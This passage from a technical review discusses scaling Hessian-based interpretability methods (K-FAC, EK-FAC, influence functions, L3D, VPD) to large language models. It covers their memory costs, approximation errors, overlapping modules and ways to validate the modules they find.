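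The coactivation groups may include weights that the model needs for almost everything. If a module is a part that one can remove without breaking the rest, these groups don't qualify, even though they are better at reproducing the target behavior. Mayner's overall recommendation to keep coactivation prioritizes reproducing the behavior over leaving the rest of the model intact.

All of these experiments used curvature to group subcomponents that ablation had already found. L3D instead uses gradients to find the components. Running L3D and VPD on the same toy networks and scoring both against the known mechanisms would directly test whether curvature or ablation finds components better.

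## What limits these methods in larger networks

Memory hardly matters when running L3D or VPD on toy networks, because they have so few weights. Running these methods on large models takes a lot of memory and computing time, and it also raises problems that would remain even if both were unlimited.

### The cost of a billion weights

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up 4 million terabytes at four bytes each. An eigenvector has only one entry per weight, so 1,000 eigenvectors take up 4 terabytes, which about 50 H100 GPUs could hold. Meterez and colleagues needed 16 of these GPUs to hold 1,200 directions for a model with about a sixth as many weights.

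Vaintrob and Rimsky estimated that the cost of finding Hessian eigenvalues is "(very roughly) quadratic" in the number of weights, while the cost of training is roughly linear. Whether this is right depends on how many eigenvectors one wants. For N weights and a fixed amount of data, the costs grow as follows:

| Goal | Numbers to store | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 directions from the Lanczos method | 1,000 × N | proportional to N |
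| Every entry of the Hessian | N² | proportional to N² |
| Every eigenvector | N² | proportional to N³ |

The top row is linear because each direction needs one Hessian-vector product, which takes about as much computation as two gradients. *Hessian Surgery*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, reports that one product on 128 images took about 5 seconds on an ordinary Apple processor for a network with 23 million weights. For a 32-billion-weight language model, Granziol and Juarev needed 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs with a batch size of 64. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) noted that nobody had published the full Hessian spectrum of a model with more than 7 billion weights. Less than a year later, he and Juarev had a rough spectrum for a model with 120 billion.

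The products still take a lot of compute in total. Meterez and colleagues computed each one on 10 million tokens, so 1,200 of them take as much compute as gradients on 24 billion tokens, eight times the 3 billion tokens they used for training. But the amount doesn't grow with the length of training, so for a model trained on a trillion tokens, the same calculation would take 2.4% of the training compute.

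Memory is the tighter limit. Storing each number in two bytes instead of four would halve memory use, and Granziol and Juarev found that this barely changed the spectrum of a model with 160 million weights. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with a different two-byte format, perhaps because they were measuring much smaller eigenvalues.

The quadratic estimate is realistic if the number of eigenvectors has to grow with the model. *Circuits in Superposition 2* suggests that the number of fixed-size circuits a network can hold is roughly proportional to its number of weights, N. Storing one direction for each circuit would then take memory proportional to N².

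Vaintrob and Rimsky proposed studying one part of a model at a time, such as a layer, because the Hessian's size grows with the square of the number of weights. But the full Hessian of a single layer can still be too large to store. A 4,096 × 16,384 weight matrix, a plausible size for an MLP layer, has 67 million weights. Its Hessian block has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, which would fill 18,000 terabytes.

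### What each shortcut discards

K-FAC makes that matrix manageable. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the input matrix A has 4,096² ≈ 17 million entries and the gradient matrix G has 16,384² ≈ 268 million. Together they take 1.1 GB, a little over four times as much as the weights, and K-FAC provides a full set of 67 million eigenvectors. Storing 1,000 eigenvectors of the exact block would take 268 GB.

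Fifteen such matrices contain about a billion weights. For a model of that size, the shortcuts compare as follows:

| Shortcut | Numbers to store | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 top eigenvectors | 10¹² | Nearly all the less steep directions |
| Exact curvature, one matrix at a time | 7 × 10¹⁶ | Curvature between matrices |
| K-FAC | 4 × 10⁹ | Curvature between matrices, and which inputs occur with which output gradients |
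| Random projection of 10,000 gradients to 8,192 numbers each | 8 × 10⁷ | Small similarities, and the location of any direction that involves many weights |
| 1,000 components, each of rank 1 in every matrix | 3 × 10⁸ | Changes of higher rank |

Random projection works equally well for any number of weights if one needs only the dot products between gradients. Converting a component back into a direction in weight space is harder. In general, a projection to 8,192 numbers can determine a direction with at most about 4,000 non-zero weights, even if the calculation is perfect. That is far fewer weights than a single attention head has, and only 0.0004% of the weights in a billion-weight model.

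A variant called EK-FAC corrects some of K-FAC's errors with little extra computation. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each of them on the data, which takes another pass over the data and one more number per weight. In the earlier example of a layer with two separate channels, suppose the channels handle 60% and 40% of the inputs instead of half each. Their exact curvatures are 0.6 and 0.4, but K-FAC gives 0.36 and 0.16, plus 0.24 for each of the two components that would connect them, which should be zero. EK-FAC gives the correct values here, but it can't correct errors in the eigenvectors.

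### How good are the approximations?

The best recent evidence comes from influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one retrained the model without a given training example. The calculation multiplies the gradient for that example by the inverse of the Hessian, then takes the dot product with the gradient for the prediction. Researchers can check the estimates by retraining.

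Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, used networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They classified 8 × 8 images of digits and compared the estimates with about 5,000 retrained networks per setting. More accurate curvature generally gave better estimates. For a network with eight hidden layers trained for 1,000 passes over the data, they divided the total loss from the exact Hessian to K-FAC among four steps:

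| Step | Share of the error in the curvature | Share of the drop in quality of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix | 0.04% | 5% |
| Drop curvature between layers | 8% | 47% |
| Use K-FAC's eigenvectors with measured eigenvalues (EK-FAC) | 51% | 9% |
| Use K-FAC's eigenvalues as well | 41% | 39% |

Dropping the curvature between layers contributed little to the error but did the most damage to the estimates. Its share of the damage ranged from 9% to 47% across the settings tested, so no single figure summarizes it well.

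Influence functions use the inverse of the Hessian, which gives flat directions the most weight. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that good estimates depend on these directions. The size of the effect could therefore differ for a method that uses only the steepest directions.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also show how to correct for what K-FAC discards. They start from EK-FAC's answer, then repeatedly measure the remaining error with exact Gauss-Newton products and apply EK-FAC again to correct it. This takes hundreds of rounds, whereas earlier methods could take thousands. For a convolutional network, the correlation with retraining rose from 0.25 to 0.6, though part of the gain came from averaging over several trained networks. McKinney and colleagues' unlearning method relies on the same kind of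 inverse, so it could use the same correction.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find training sentences with a particular grammatical feature. They used GPT-2-style language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. K-FAC did best on all four features, and gradients without curvature correction were consistently the weakest. The EK-FAC correction brought no clear improvement.

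K-FAC therefore captures something useful about these models, but the results were uneven. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the right feature. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a simple keyword search reached 100%. These models are also too large to compare K-FAC with the exact Hessian, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy K-FAC lost.

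### Modules that span several layers

Dropping the curvature between layers is especially harmful when looking for modules, because it removes the evidence that weights in different layers work together. Consider two networks, each with weights a₁ and a₂ in the first layer and b₁ and b₂ in the second:

- Network P computes y₁ = b₁a₁x₁ and y₂ = b₂a₂x₂.
- Network Q computes y₁ = b₂a₁x₁ and y₂ = b₁a₂x₂.

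All the weights are 1, the inputs are uncorrelated with a mean square of 1, and both networks fit their data perfectly. With half the squared error as the loss, their Hessians over (a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂) are

```
P: | 1  0  1  0 |      Q: | 1  0  0  1 |
   | 0  1  0  1 |         | 0  1  1  0 |
   | 1  0  1  0 |         | 0  1  1  0 |
   | 0  1  0  1 |         | 1  0  0  1 |
```

A layer-by-layer method keeps only the top-left and bottom-right 2 × 2 blocks, which are the same for P and Q, so it can't detect that a₁ works with b₁ in P and with b₂ in Q.

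In ReLU networks, such a method also discards the entire difference between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with the output w₂·ReLU(w₁x). Its second derivative with respect to either weight alone is zero, but the mixed derivative is x whenever the neuron is active. Transformers have further terms of this kind. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) derives formulas for the second derivatives of a transformer block's output, including the mixed derivatives between its attention and MLP weights.

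In the earlier estimate for Qwen-0.6B, a layer's own block contributes about three times as much squared curvature as an average block linking it to another layer. But each layer has 27 of these linking blocks, so together they contribute more than the layer's own block.

Hong and colleagues describe a proof that the curvature between blocks becomes relatively small as the number of classes grows, which would favor language models because their vocabularies are large. But the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, both with random weights, and the Qwen result suggests that it doesn't carry over to trained transformers.

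Hessian-vector products can find these links without storing them. For network P, multiplying the Hessian by (1, 0, 0, 0), a step in a₁ alone, gives (1, 0, 1, 0), so a₁ is linked to b₁. For network Q, the same step gives (1, 0, 0, 1). In a large model, a single Hessian-vector product could similarly show which weights in other layers interact with a candidate module.

If the candidate subcomponents are already known, one can compute all the links between them. VPD's language model used about 10,000 subcomponents, so a Fisher matrix with one row and one column for each would have only 100 million entries. Grouping the subcomponents with this matrix would test whether K-FAC did poorly in Mayner's comparison because it leaves out links between layers.

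### Overlapping modules

Eigenvectors are perpendicular, but modules in superposition overlap, and more memory would not solve this problem. How serious it is depends on the space in which one looks for modules. In the earlier estimate, a network with layers 1,000 neurons wide could hold 2,500 circuits, each 10 neurons wide. The circuits need 2,500 × 100 = 250,000 weights per layer and each layer has a million, so weight space has enough perpendicular directions for all of them.

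The circuits together have 25,000 neurons per layer, but the activation space of a layer of width 1,000 has only 1,000 perpendicular axes, so the neurons cannot each have their own. K-FAC and the Local Interaction Basis both build their components from such axes, which may be one reason the Local Interaction Basis found no modules in language models.

Even in weight space, a slight overlap between two modules' directions can mix the modules in the Hessian's eigenvectors. If the modules have the same curvature and their directions a and b have a cosine of 0.01, the eigenvectors of the summed Hessian lie along a + b and a − b, so each is an equal mixture of the two modules even though a and b are almost perpendicular. In general, strong mixing begins when the cosine is about as large as the relative difference between the two curvatures.

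The relative gap between neighboring eigenvalues becomes very small deep in the spectrum. Under the power law that Meterez and colleagues found in the tail, the gap is about 1/i at the i-th eigenvalue. Two random directions in a space of a billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003. If each module had one direction and the modules' curvatures followed the same law, chance overlap alone would start to mix neighboring modules at around the 30,000th, where the gap is about as small as that cosine. Computing the eigenvectors more precisely would not separate these modules, because the exact eigenvectors are themselves mixtures.

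NPEFF, L3D and VPD avoid this problem because their components don't have to be perpendicular, but they rely on different examples using different modules.

### Models that are not at a minimum

The steepest eigenvectors are easiest to interpret at a minimum, but large models are rarely at one. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a step of length t changes the loss by about gt + ½λt², where g is the slope. The two terms are equal in size at t = 2|g|/λ. If g = 0.01, this length is 0.02 when λ = 1 but 20 when λ = 0.001. The slope therefore matters more than the curvature for most steps along a flat direction.

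At the end of training, Meterez and colleagues measured the slope g along each eigenvector and estimated how much further the loss could fall in that direction as g²/(2λ), where λ is the curvature including Adam's rescaling. For eigenvectors a hundred times further down the tail of the spectrum, the Gauss-Newton curvature is about 80 times lower, but the available improvement falls only by about half. Flat directions in the training loss therefore still matter for training, and moving along them isn't necessarily harmless.

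Another problem is that some directions have negative curvature. The loss curves downward along them, so a large negative eigenvalue doesn't indicate a part of the network that the current behavior depends on. Vaintrob and Rimsky suggest searching only perpendicular to the gradient and discarding any negative eigenvalues, but they did not test this.

Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix also removes negative curvature, but it can discard useful information when a network is poorly trained. When Hong and colleagues trained for only 10 passes over the data, this replacement accounted for 3.5% of the curvature error but 72% of the drop in quality. The behavioral loss works better for finding modules because its Hessian at the trained weights equals its Gauss-Newton matrix, so no information is lost.

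### How far the quadratic approximation holds

Curvature reliably predicts the effects of small weight changes, but breaking a module usually takes a larger change. The random changes that Ji and colleagues tested successfully in Pythia-1B were about 2.5% of a weight's typical size, whereas removing a component changes it by 100%.

Meterez and colleagues tested the quadratic approximation to the loss by training on it from several checkpoints during training and comparing the result with ordinary training. They also tested a version that treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights but keeps the exact loss function. The table shows how long each approximation predicted the drop in the loss to within 10%, as a share of the training run. The ranges cover three batch sizes, and the longest period tested was 10% of the run.

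| Training completed at the start | Quadratic loss | Linear outputs, exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0–1.9% | 1.0–2.3% |
| 70% | 1.0–4.8% | 3.5–7.7% |
| 90% | 8.4–10% | 10% |

The approximations worked much better near the end of training. This may be partly because the learning rate had fallen by then, so the weights moved less per token. The results also don't show how far the weights can move before the approximations become inaccurate, and a step chosen to break a module may behave differently from an ordinary training step.

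The second version usually did better, which suggests an improvement for methods that find modules that would take little extra compute. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.999, and a change to the weights lowers that answer's score by 10 relative to the other. The quadratic estimate of the KL divergence is 0.05, but the true value is 3.1. Estimating the change in the scores linearly and then computing the probabilities exactly would avoid this error. It would not fix errors from nonlinear steps inside the network, such as saturated attention.

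### Checking results without known modules

Researchers can compare the components they find in toy networks with known mechanisms, but in a large language model they have to rely on indirect measures. For example, they can't tell from L3D's 40% reconstruction error on an attention block whether its subnetworks are real modules. The measures can also conflict. In Mayner's test on a 67-million-weight model, the groups that best reproduced a behavior also did the most damage elsewhere when removed.

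The experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues suggests a partial substitute. They trained each model twice, once on all the data and once without the sentences that contained a chosen feature, to check what the model had learned from those sentences. One feature was words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of test pairs when trained on all the data, but in only 54% when trained without those sentences, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

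Such pairs of models could test methods that find modules. Given the fully trained model, a method should find a weight change that lowers the model's accuracy on "anymore" to about the level of the other model without changing its other predictions.

This would work only for abilities that depend on identifiable data. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported particular facts from a Wikipedia dataset, accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Even when removing the data removes an ability, that ability may be spread over several modules in the fully trained model or combined with other abilities.
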